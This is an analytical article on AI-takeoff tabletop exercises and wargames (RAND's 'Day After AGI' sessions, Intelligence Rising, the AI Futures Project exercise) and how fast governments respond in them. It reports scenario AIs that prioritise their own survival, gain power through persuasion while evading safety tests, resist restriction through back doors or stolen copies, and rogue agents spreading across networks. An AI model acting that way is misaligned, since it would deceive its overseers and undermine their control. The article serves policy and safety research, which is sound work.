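# Tabletop exercises and wargames of AI takeoff, and what they show about response speed

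## What these exercises are, and why a crisis response takes time

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play roles in an unfolding crisis and say what they would do, without moving any real resources. In a wargame, players also have opposing or differing aims, and each move they make changes the situation the others face. Armies and emergency agencies have long used both. Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and some governments have applied them to artificial intelligence, with players acting as officials, company heads or AI systems while AI advances very quickly. RAND, an American policy research organisation, reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that its own centre has run "hundreds" of such simulations.

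The usual argument for these exercises is that people who have worked through an imagined crisis should handle a real one better, including by responding sooner. It is hard to tell whether exercises do speed up responses, partly because the word "exercise" covers events that have little in common.

### The classes of exercise

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains the standard American classification of exercises. Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) lists seven types, four discussion-based and three operations-based.

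Among the discussion-based classes, a seminar is similar to a lecture. Experts present plans, authorities or strategies to people who need to know them, with little time pressure. In a workshop, a group produces something, such as a standard operating procedure or a mutual aid agreement. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator presents a scenario set at a simulated time, and the players work through a list of problems as a group. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a basic tabletop, in which the scenario stays fixed, from an advanced one, in which pre-scripted messages keep changing it and the players' decisions affect what happens next. A game, the class that includes wargames, has rules, data and often two or more teams, and it explores the consequences of the players' decisions. Some designers script those consequences in advance, and others determine them during play. The pace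 can be slow and deliberate or fast and stressful.

Operations-based exercises involve a real-time response, such as opening communications or mobilising staff. A drill practises one function in one organisation, for example an evacuation, and evaluators measure the result against an established standard. A functional exercise tests how staff manage a response, using their actual plans and procedures in real time. Controllers feed them events from a prepared list and usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send crews and equipment to a site and act as if the incident had occurred.

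Only the drill, the functional exercise and the full-scale exercise use real procedures, so only they can measure how long a response takes. If a county's emergency staff need ninety minutes to reach every hospital in a functional exercise, that time is a measurement. Tabletop players may say that they would call the hospitals at once, but they don't make the calls, so the exercise can't show how long the calls would take. The designer also decides how much time passes in a tabletop scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour RAND exercises on AI with two turns set a week apart, and the facilitator announces when the week has passed. Time compression, the ratio of the scenario time that a turn represents to the real time players have to play it, is a design choice and does not show how long a government would need.

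FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises over several years, so that plans that began in discussion can later be practiced in a full-scale exercise. The RAND exercises on AI are tabletops, which are discussion-based and come early in such a series.

### From wargames to "The Day After"

Prussian officers were playing Kriegsspiel, a map game with an umpire, by the 1820s, and military staffs have used wargames ever since to test plans against an opponent who fights back. Cold War game designers also had to represent the national leaders who would decide whether to go to war. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes work at RAND on computer programs that stood in for the Soviet or American leadership, based on an explicit "image" of how those leaders make decisions.

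In RAND's nuclear exercises of the early 1990s, people played those roles, but nobody played the opponent. Millot, Molander and Wilson ran the exercises for the US Air Force to learn how Washington's defence community would approach the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and described them in *"The Day After..." Study* (1993). More than 200 officials, officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists took part. There were four scenarios: a loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia.

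Groups of 6 to 12 participants acted as advisers to the president and went through three steps, each ending in a decision memo. In "The Day Of", they faced a critical change in the nuclear status quo. In "The Day After", they dealt with nuclear use in the same scenario. "The Day Before" was set months or years earlier, and they considered what policies would make such a crisis less likely or less damaging.

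Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, but rejected it. Individual games might unfold very differently, making participants' strategies hard to compare, and running the games would distract the researchers from observing. The format they chose is good for collecting and comparing opinions, but it was not intended to measure how long decisions take. The researchers called the project exploratory and claimed no statistical relevance for its findings.

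Smith and colleagues drew on this format for AI. Their players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the American president on security, and face two stages of one crisis. Some sessions also look back at what could have prevented it, as "The Day Before" did. Other AI exercise designers have kept the opposing teams and multiple rounds of a wargame.

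### AI takeoff and the warning window

Many of the AI exercises simulate some part of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The starting point is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Smith and colleagues note that experts disagree on the definition, and that some definitions depend on how quickly such a system could reach superhuman ability.

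A takeoff could be fast because AI can do AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a company that hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its current model gets the next model sooner. That model does even more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system would develop its own successor without human help.

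The warning window is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which a response no longer helps. Suppose, as a simple case, that the sign appears at one level of capability and the danger arrives *d* points higher on some index, while capability rises by *r* points a year. The length of the window in years is then

*W* = *d* / *r*

and doubling *r* halves it. Response latency, *L*, is the time from the first usable sign to an action that takes effect. The response is in time only if *L* is smaller than *W*.

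METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated how *r* has changed at one AI developer, Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research there and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the rate, progress that used to take twelve months takes a little over six, and across the interval it takes between four and eight.

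The size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on internal use at OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can manage in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, warning windows are longer than the index implies, but a plan that relied on having as much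 time as a year ago would still be a poor one.

Measuring the pace also takes time. According to dates given by The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more models in roughly the months that METR spent on its investigation. A single incident during a takeoff could leave much less time than any yearly trend implies. If an AI agent is copying itself from network to network, officials may have days or hours to respond.

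### The six steps of a response

A response can be slow for several quite different reasons, so it helps to divide the delay into six steps, which are the same for an AI incident and a disease outbreak. The AI examples loosely follow the RAND scenario, in which a large cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents.

| Step | AI incident | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
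| Detect | Water and power companies report that their control systems are failing | A hospital notices several patients with an unusual pneumonia |
| Verify and attribute | Analysts work out whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI agent caused the failures | A laboratory identifies the virus and epidemiologists confirm that it spreads between people |
| Convene | The National Security Advisor calls the Principals Committee together | The health minister calls in the chief medical officer and the hospital heads |
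| Decide | The committee recommends isolating certain data centres | The group recommends closing schools |
| Obtain authority and money | Lawyers find a legal power to order private companies to disconnect, and officials find funds for backup systems | The government declares an emergency and the legislature votes money for tests |
| Carry out | Engineers cut the connections and run the water plants by hand | Schools close and clinics begin testing |

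If each step has to wait for the one before it, *L* is the sum of six durations and depends mostly on the longest. Saving an hour in a meeting makes little difference if the legislature takes a month to release the money. But steps can overlap. Lawyers can look for the legal power to act while analysts are still arguing about the culprit, and a government can start on no-regret actions, which are worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis proves true. Players in the RAND sessions counted stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure among these.

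### Two routes from an exercise to a faster response

An exercise can shorten response time by training the people who will have to make decisions in a crisis. They learn who holds which powers, whom to call and what to ask first, so they don't have to spend hours finding out during a real one. FEMA's doctrine lists familiarity with roles and responsibilities first among the benefits of a well-designed exercise.

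To find evidence of this, researchers could give the same timed task to teams that had practised and to similar teams that had not, or look for a real event in which officials who had taken part in an exercise completed a step faster than comparable officials who had not. For a real event, they would also need to show that the trained officials were still in their posts, because people take their training with them when they leave. Cabinet members also get no training from a session in which think-tank analysts play their roles.

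An exercise can also reveal a gap that the institution then fixes. Suppose players discover that nobody has a list of whom to call at each data centre. The organisers record this in an after-action report, a written account of what worked and what was missing. The institution turns the finding into a corrective action, a specific fix with an owner and a deadline, and somebody compiles the list. From then on the calls take less time, whoever is in office. FEMA's exercise cycle ends with a phase in which organisations track corrective actions until they have resolved them.

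Evidence that an exercise sped up crisis response would be records showing that it found a problem, that a named person or office was responsible for fixing it, that the fix was completed, and that the affected step went faster in a later exercise or emergency. Records that end with the exercise report show only that the exercise was good at finding problems. If the same problem appears in the next report, the fix failed or never began.

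Either kind of evidence can mislead, because institutions that hold exercises may differ in other ways from those that do not. A well-funded health agency will probably practise more and respond faster, and its funding may explain both. Officials may also have known about a gap and begun to repair it before any exercise exposed it. Timing the same step in the same institution before and after a repair removes some of this doubt.

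Pandemic planning offers the best evidence on whether exercises shorten the time that real decisions take or mainly produce lists of gaps that go unfixed. American officials and experts held two large pandemic exercises in 2019, Crimson Contagion and Event 201, and COVID-19 followed within months. AI exercises have faced no test of that size, although the 2026 hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents offer a partial one.

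## Multi-round takeoff games: Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project exercise

Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise both run over several rounds, so players face the consequences of their earlier actions and inaction. A government team that ignores a warning in the second round, for example, may face the consequences in the fourth. This makes late responses easier to see than in a single meeting about one crisis, although neither game was designed to measure how quickly players respond.

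Intelligence Rising is the older of the two. It began as a role-play that Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin tried in 2017, when the first two worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), that session "did not end well". The designers wrote structured rules in 2019, moved the game online during the pandemic and returned to in-person play in 2022. A standard session takes about four hours, with 4 to 12 players. Each round represents two years and a game often covers ten to fourteen, so players often have five to seven rounds to notice a problem and respond.

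### One round of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. Two of the four teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for soft power (influence over others), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (ability to hack and to keep hackers out). It also has a budget and a capacity for AI research that combines researchers, data and computing power.

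The teams negotiate first. Government players court the companies, the companies lobby governments, and rivals discuss possible deals. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. It can take two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players can describe in a sentence, such as a treaty, a recruitment drive, a naval blockade or a break-in at a rival's laboratory. It also divides its research capacity among projects. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret from everyone except the facilitator.

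Research moves a team along a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each advance opens up new applications, many of which bring "concerns", the designers' word for harmful consequences that players can try to limit. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), the designers' term for either an AGI that pursues goals or a broad collection of AI services with a comparable effect on the world. Safety research is also on the tree and competes with everything else for the same capacity.

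The facilitator then rules on all the moves at once, using the teams' scores, dice and a good deal of judgement. Suppose Alphabet puts most of its research into the next level of language AI, while China orders a secret operation to steal the results. The facilitator compares the two teams' cyber power and someone rolls the dice. If the attack succeeds, China gets the research, and Alphabet may not find out until several rounds later. In the games the designers studied, such thefts often surprised players near the end.

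Some rulings stand in for steps that would take a real government a long time. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawsuits. These rulings represent obtaining authority, one of the six steps of a response. But in the game, the team either gets authority within the round or fails to, whereas a real administration might get it after a year in court, when it no longer helps.

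Finally, the facilitator tells the players how the world has changed and adjusts a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. Every second round includes a US presidential election, which the facilitator decides by rolling dice, taking into account factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. Most games continue until a team tries to deploy RTAI, and a final roll determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately, and one failed roll means a bad outcome for everyone.

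### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri drew their findings from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The first three had run the games. Saeri, who had not, led an exercise in which each facilitator separately listed his answers to three questions and the group then sorted the answers into clusters on a virtual board. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 games, so much of the remaining evidence depends on memory. Their statements that something happened in "most games" are impressions based on experience rather than a count.

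The players were mostly well informed about AI. At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge, and the groups came from places such as think tanks, university courses, AI companies and student societies. The study does not list government among the types of group. Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* that he would like to bring the game to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration. The slow government responses in the game therefore mainly reflect how informed outsiders imagine a government would behave.

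Players in Intelligence Rising imagined governments responding to AI very slowly. Companies would release a new generation of AI, problems would follow, and the government teams would deal with those problems while the companies moved on to the next generation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw this cycle repeat several times within a game. Even when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing radically transformative AI (RTAI), some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. Others wanted to regulate but couldn't think of a measure that would do much good. Sometimes a government acted firmly on AI safety early on but turned to other goals in later rounds.

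*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives an example of the harm the delay caused. Global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, mainly because nobody had dealt with earlier concerns and the United States and China had made hostile moves against each other. American teams were often preoccupied with elections and could use their actions purely to win the next one. If the presidency changed parties, that could also end agreements that had taken several rounds to negotiate.

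Part of this lateness comes from the rules. A government gets two policy actions per round, or one a year, so a president who uses one on re-election gives up half of the state's capacity to respond in that round. Real governments have many agencies working at once, but their leaders have limited attention, and the designers introduced the limit on actions to make attention scarce.

Company teams almost always raced one another when research was public. They poached researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later research. Governments usually joined in by backing their own companies with money, contracts or partnerships, and in a large minority of games the two states raced each other directly. Often more than one team reached RTAI in the last round. Since one unsafe system was enough to make the game end badly, a company that slowed down alone could not be sure of making anyone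 safer.

In negotiations, the company players spent a good deal of time telling both governments how much safety mattered, but companies pursuing RTAI put most of their research capacity into new capabilities. Once RTAI was close, they rushed to do the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all games, the facilitator asked the deploying team at the very end whether it wanted to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the safety arguments well and some had been making them throughout the game.

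This is probably the study's most striking result, because nothing in the rules forced it, but it should be interpreted carefully. A team that waits may lose to a rival, and real companies face the same pressure. But the players also know that the session is nearly over and that a dice roll will decide how it ends. Unlike a company executive, they don't have to live with the consequences of deploying an unsafe system.

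In the last rounds of quite a few games, the side that was behind in AI attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. Some attacks were cyber operations and others were military, and in a few games a state used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, largely to gain control of chip manufacturing. These invasions set American companies back but didn't stop AI progress. The facilitators believe the side that is behind attacks because it expects the winner's AI to end its independence for good. They came to think that states need an agreement guaranteeing each other's autonomy before anyone is close to winning.

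Players tried to negotiate at that stage, but usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states in the time they had. Hurried agreements often broke down within minutes. In the few games with a deal to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more work into verification, but at least one team usually cheated. Teams that had waited through the early rounds could still act quickly at the end, but their quick options were mostly attacks, since verification and trust take several rounds to build.

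### When players slowed down

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the games that ended well almost always needed cooperation between states, whether by sharing research, coordinating on safety or agreeing on regulation. In many cases, pausing before anyone reached the top level of the technology tree also led to better outcomes, because it left time to check the safety of existing systems. The facilitators admit that such caution is "perhaps less realistic". In almost every game at least one team took up AI safety, sometimes only midway through, and the Chinese players were generally at least as diligent about it as the American ones.

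So players did slow down, but by agreement and one or more levels before the end. Everybody refused to stop alone once they had the finished system. In a real response, the useful part of the warning window would therefore come much earlier than the moment of greatest alarm.

Cooperation that began early did not always last, as one online game with five players shows. The two people playing the United States wanted to cooperate from the start, and after about six years of game time they had brought China, Alphabet and Tencent into an agreement to stop most research on new capabilities and concentrate on safety. The agreement had no arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing had not signed it and continued their research. The person playing China had asked for the role to outmanoeuvre well-meaning opponents, and had been secretly building up cyber power since the first round.

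When the Americans noticed how far ahead China had got, they sped up. They told Alphabet that they would look the other way while it researched cyber weapons, in breach of their own agreement. Alphabet instead openly researched human-level decision-making, which put it one step from AGI. By the time one of the American players understood what was happening, the team had used both of its actions for the round. It could still have asked the facilitator to let it send troops into Alphabet, but no one raised the idea in the two minutes or so that were left.

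China attacked Alphabet's servers and headquarters within the round. This shocked the Alphabet player, because neither government had done anything about the other companies' research in earlier years. The United States responded with nuclear weapons and was close to collapse by the end of the game. China gained a decisive advantage through cyber power, spent years checking the safety of its own AI and then deployed it, and the last roll came out safe.

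Whether that is a good ending depends on how one weighs the AI doing what its makers wanted against the earlier nuclear strike and the ruin of one of the two states. If this game was among the 43, the years of checking are also hard to reconcile with the finding that no team delayed for safety's sake. One possible explanation is that China had no rival left who could overtake it while it waited. The Americans had seen the danger from AI at the start and acted on it, but they gave way when the danger of losing to China seemed more urgent.

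### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. It runs its tabletop exercise for other groups on request and lets them run it themselves. The exercise covers a much shorter period than Intelligence Rising, in more detail. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part in one session, describes about a dozen people around a conference table, playing roles that included a US president and a chief of staff. One man represented the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. A full session can take more than six hours.

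Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended and that the first powerful ones might or might not do so. A bad roll gave him an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival above the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted. Each round, it became more capable, including at training stronger successors, while the human players pursued their own characters' aims.

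Intelligence Rising also uses dice, but there they settle whether the AI is safe at the very end, so nobody can investigate beforehand. In the AI Futures exercise, the AI has its goals from the start and a person acts on them. The other players can look for signs of trouble and test the system to try to find it out. This brings the first two steps of a response, detection and verification, into the game. An obvious weakness, as Adler points out, is that the person playing the AI isn't a superintelligence, and a real one would presumably have better plans.

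*AI 2027*, the scenario that the group published in 2025, drew on games of this kind as well as on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. It describes, month by month, how self-improving AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027, and it has two endings, one disastrous and one not. The writers also used the games to judge whether events were plausible. A reader objected that the scenario's misaligned AI would surely resist when the company moved to restrict it, perhaps by planting a back door in the network or letting a competitor steal a copy. One of the writers thought this was a good objection, but replied that none of those things had happened in their wargames, though perhaps the players had lacked imagination.

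In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the better ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. They think Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to restrain the leading company and the White House. As the scenario goes on, the public learns of each advance later and later because the company keeps its best models to itself. Governments also lag in Intelligence Rising, but here the writers put the lag into the story.

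The exercise now draws on the scenario, since AI abilities in Adler's session advanced at the pace *AI 2027* forecasts. A session that ends the way the scenario does is therefore weak evidence for the scenario.

### Two variants, two endings

The organisers have also run a variant in which the American president takes the risk of losing control of AI far more seriously than the designers expect a real president to, and handles it competently. Players called this version "Plan A". The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and in the session that one player has described, the humans won easily.

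The same player later took part in a session where China had the competent and worried leadership, while the other teams behaved roughly as their real counterparts might. China regarded both AI takeover and American dominance as unacceptable, and this time the AIs won easily.

China was defeated because it couldn't get anybody else to stop, even though it had noticed the danger from the first round. An American government that proposes a pause can threaten to go on and probably win the race, so China has good reason to accept almost any share it is offered. China can't make that threat. It had less computing power and less influence abroad, and even economic partners such as Brazil refused to support its counterproposal for fear of opposing the United States. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for anything else. Kokotajlo thought the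 Chinese team could have pressed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to see somebody try.

The American companies failed to detect that the AI was seeking power, which it did within certain ethical limits. They tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they found nothing. Meanwhile, the AI gained influence through persuasion, well before it was superhumanly persuasive. Anyone important needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs used disagreements among the humans to advance their own aims. The player was unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive as they are in these exercises.

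The two sessions had different players, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the variant alone. As in the 43-game study, the players who slowed AI down did so through a deal between states, proposed by a state that the others had too much to lose by refusing. Even a government that recognises the danger at once will respond slowly if the power to act lies with someone who doesn't.

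### A shorter game, and changes to the rules

The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix designed *The Endgame*, a megagame (a role-play for dozens of people at once). *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026), by a game designer who attended a test in Berkeley, describes about 40 players representing AI companies, investors, governments, the public and the AI itself over three rounds. A player who had also taken part in an AI Futures exercise commented that players perhaps learned about as much from the megagame in 1.5 hours as from the exercise in more than six.

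That is one person's tentative impression, and what players feel they have learned is a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis. Still, it matters for officials, who are far more likely to give up ninety minutes than a day. Gruetzemacher takes the opposite view of his own game. He told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours. The two views are compatible if the games teach different things. Players can learn in ninety minutes that AI might move very fast and that everybody will be competing, but they need a longer game to see an agreement from the second round fall apart in the fifth.

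*The Endgame* gave up some structure to stay short. It put no explicit limit on what a team could do in a turn. If OpenAI's players wanted to release a new model, they announced it, and the game master decided what happened. The United States and China were at war early on. The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then tried to overthrow the American government, which the game never resolved. Players were also unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals misusing a powerful model.

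The designer proposes several changes for a second version. Each team's moves would use up limited stocks of computing power, talent, capital, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity. The AI players would begin mostly as spectators and gain abilities as the companies released stronger models, without the other teams knowing the extent of those abilities. Humanity might then lose "slowly, then all at once". These changes would make the game better for studying response speed, because teams would face delays, such as having to build a factory before using it, and would have a hidden, growing danger to detect.

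Intelligence Rising has also changed. Since 2023, some sessions have used a "policy tree", a ready list of options that reflects the growing research on how to govern advanced AI. It might help government players, who often can't think of anything useful to do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those sessions out of their analysis, so their study can't show whether the policy tree led governments to act sooner. They also added rules for computing power to the game after a participant asked for them.

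All of these games are also limited by their reliance on a facilitator to judge how well unusual responses would work, and a real crisis might call for such responses. The player who compared the megagame with the AI Futures exercise wished that both had given accurate answers to players' creative strategies, but in practice the game master had time only for quick improvised rulings.

### How far the designers' assumptions decide the outcome

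One objection to these games is that their results reflect their designers' assumptions, and the designers of Intelligence Rising concede much of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act first. They also made technological progress faster than their own median estimate. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran every session in the study and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, knowingly or not. We can therefore hardly treat it as a finding that governments fall behind in the game.

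Their answer is partly that the game is a teaching tool, meant to make transformative AI and its risks feel plausible to people who might otherwise dismiss them. The fast pace served that purpose and also kept the political map recognisable. The designers did not claim at the time that the pace was accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that, to their chagrin, the sped-up version turned out closer to real events than they had expected. They would like other teams to develop their own games and compare results.

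The reply about pace is fair, but it only covers progress up to 2024. It supports the assumption that AI advances quickly, but not the assumption that governments do nothing about it until the damage is visible.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a similar answer about *AI 2027*. They say that the scenario shows something like their most likely single path, and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. They assume that once the fictional leading company has AI that outperforms the best human programmers, better algorithms arrive four times as fast. Since algorithms have historically accounted for about half of all progress and computing power for the rest, they put the overall speed-up at roughly two. They call the factor of four an uncertain best guess.

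The rules of Intelligence Rising dictate that unregulated companies cause trouble and that a government has two policy actions per round, but the players themselves chose to break agreements, and every team declined to wait when the facilitator offered the chance. Those choices are better evidence of how people behave, though the game's design also influences them. One team can win or everyone can lose, and in at least one version the players had no way to win together. The American player who helped wreck the agreement in the online game found it unnerving to have given up on cooperation so easily, and wished for a version with a shared victory.

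Results from other games would help more if those games started from different premises. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* reused the AI Futures exercise, first unchanged and then with a new scenario about animal welfare, in four rounds over three hours. In *AGI Multi Agent Alignment Simulation*, AI models play the companies, and the write-up compares the results with the patterns from Intelligence Rising. But these companies also start out competing for computing power, capital and influence, so if races break out in the simulation too, the shared premise may be the cause.

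A better test is to keep a game the same and change one assumption, as the AI Futures organisers did when they moved the worried leadership from Washington to Beijing. Organisers could test speed the same way, by halving the rate of progress in half the sessions and checking whether governments still acted too late. If they did, more time would not be the remedy, and researchers would have to look at how the players used it. The 43 Intelligence Rising games can't be used to test this, because the designers made no significant changes to the core rules during the four years studied.

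## RAND's simulated White House meetings on AGI crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises cover one crisis in two simulated meetings of the president's security advisers, whereas Intelligence Rising covers a decade or more of rivalry in an afternoon. The players hear what has happened, argue about it and make a recommendation. They don't compete, roll dice or build up scores. Such a short exercise can't show how years of neglect add up, but it shows in more detail than the longer games what officials want to know before they commit to an action and what they find they have no means of doing.

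RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs the exercises under the name Infinite Potential. In October 2025, Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported that the team had held 52 sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. He also reported that players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them. That works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND now reports "hundreds" of simulations.

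Smith and colleagues expect the US government to develop AGI policy mostly in response to crises and specific incidents rather than in advance, because AGI's effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. Officials can still prepare by working out what they would need in a crisis, so each session in the series looks for the key issues players had to decide, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks they wanted, meaning written plans for who does what in a given kind of crisis.

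### How a session runs

A session has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In most of the sessions RAND has described, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury or the State Department, but doesn't have to imitate the person who heads it.

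In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss their goals and weigh courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. The facilitator then moves the scenario forward, usually making the crisis worse, and a second briefing follows. At the end, the players assess their first response given what they now know. Some sessions also look back at how the crisis might have been prevented, which RAND calls backcasting.

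RAND normally sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and asks players to assume that technology, world politics and the weak points of infrastructure are much as they are today. Robot Insurgency used an even nearer date, with players in spring 2025 facing a crisis in late 2025 or early 2026. A near date keeps the discussion on existing agencies and powers, but it also assumes that defences do not improve before the crisis begins.

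A notetaker records the needs that players state and those that their discussion implies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes and identify the issues that decisions seemed to depend on. When an after-action report says that players wanted a capability, several of them may have asked for it, or an analyst may have inferred the need from their discussion. Smith and colleagues usually say whether a point came up in one session, two or all of them, but not how many players made it.

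The designers also revise the scenario as they go. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an early use of the "Day After" method, on a computer-network crisis in a conflict between Iran and the United States set around 2000. RAND ran that exercise six times in the first half of 1995, revising it along the way and using each session to refine its ideas. The Robot Insurgency team likewise made small changes to the scenario and the options between its four runs. Such changes sharpen the discussion, but they mean that the four runs are not strict repeats of one experiment.

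These sessions leave out several of the six steps of a response. The committee is already assembled when play begins, the staffs have already prepared options, and the script sets when investigators finish their work. RAND also writes both turns beforehand, so a committee that hesitates in the first turn faces the same second turn as one that acts at once. The sessions therefore can't show the consequences of a delay. Like any tabletop, they also can't show how long a decision takes. They are more useful for finding where players stop because they lack information or a means of acting.

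### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit American systems that connect software to physical machines: autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the committee has to advise the president on a response. The options range from military action to shutting down digital systems.

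One week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machines and networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories. No one controls them or knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

The designers chose this plot because it covers two dangers, a state using AI to carry out a cyberattack and a loss of control over the AI itself. They chose to emphasize the second. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, but justify the choice by how large the damage might be. The four runs are therefore evidence about what a committee would want if control were lost, not about how likely that is.

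### Why attribution held everything up

In all four sessions, the players argued about who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If China had done it, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, the United States and China would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

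The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a common threat. Mistaking a rogue agent for a Chinese attack would antagonise the partner the US most needed, while the opposite mistake would mean discussing US defences with the attacker. It was therefore reasonable to want to wait for better evidence, even though the agents kept spreading in the meantime.

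No-regret actions can begin before attribution, but any response that depends on who the culprit is has to wait for it. In Robot Insurgency, attribution takes about a week because the designers set it that way. A real investigation could take much longer and might produce only a probability, whereas players receive confirmation at the start of the second turn.

The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and this uncertainty affected them differently from uncertainty about the culprit. They said it would push them towards more aggressive and more preventive action, even if the action itself caused disruption. A committee in this position is therefore under pressure to act before it knows whom to act against, which is dangerous when one of the suspects is a nuclear power.

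Many players thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn because the agents had already spread so far. On that view, the warning window had closed, or almost closed, before the committee learned what it was facing. Faster attribution, such as cutting *A* from a week to a day, would help only if somebody could then stop the agents, which these players doubted.

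### No-regret actions

The players did name three kinds of no-regret action. One was to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as commanders' communication systems. Another was to isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised. The third was to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Officials could take these actions without waiting for attribution, but some would take effect much sooner than others. Isolating a data centre could limit the damage within hours if officials knew which one to isolate. Strengthening the defences of water plants and power grids is slow, and is mostly useful if done before an attack. A plan for dealing with robots would help if it already existed, but devising one during an attack would add another step to the response.

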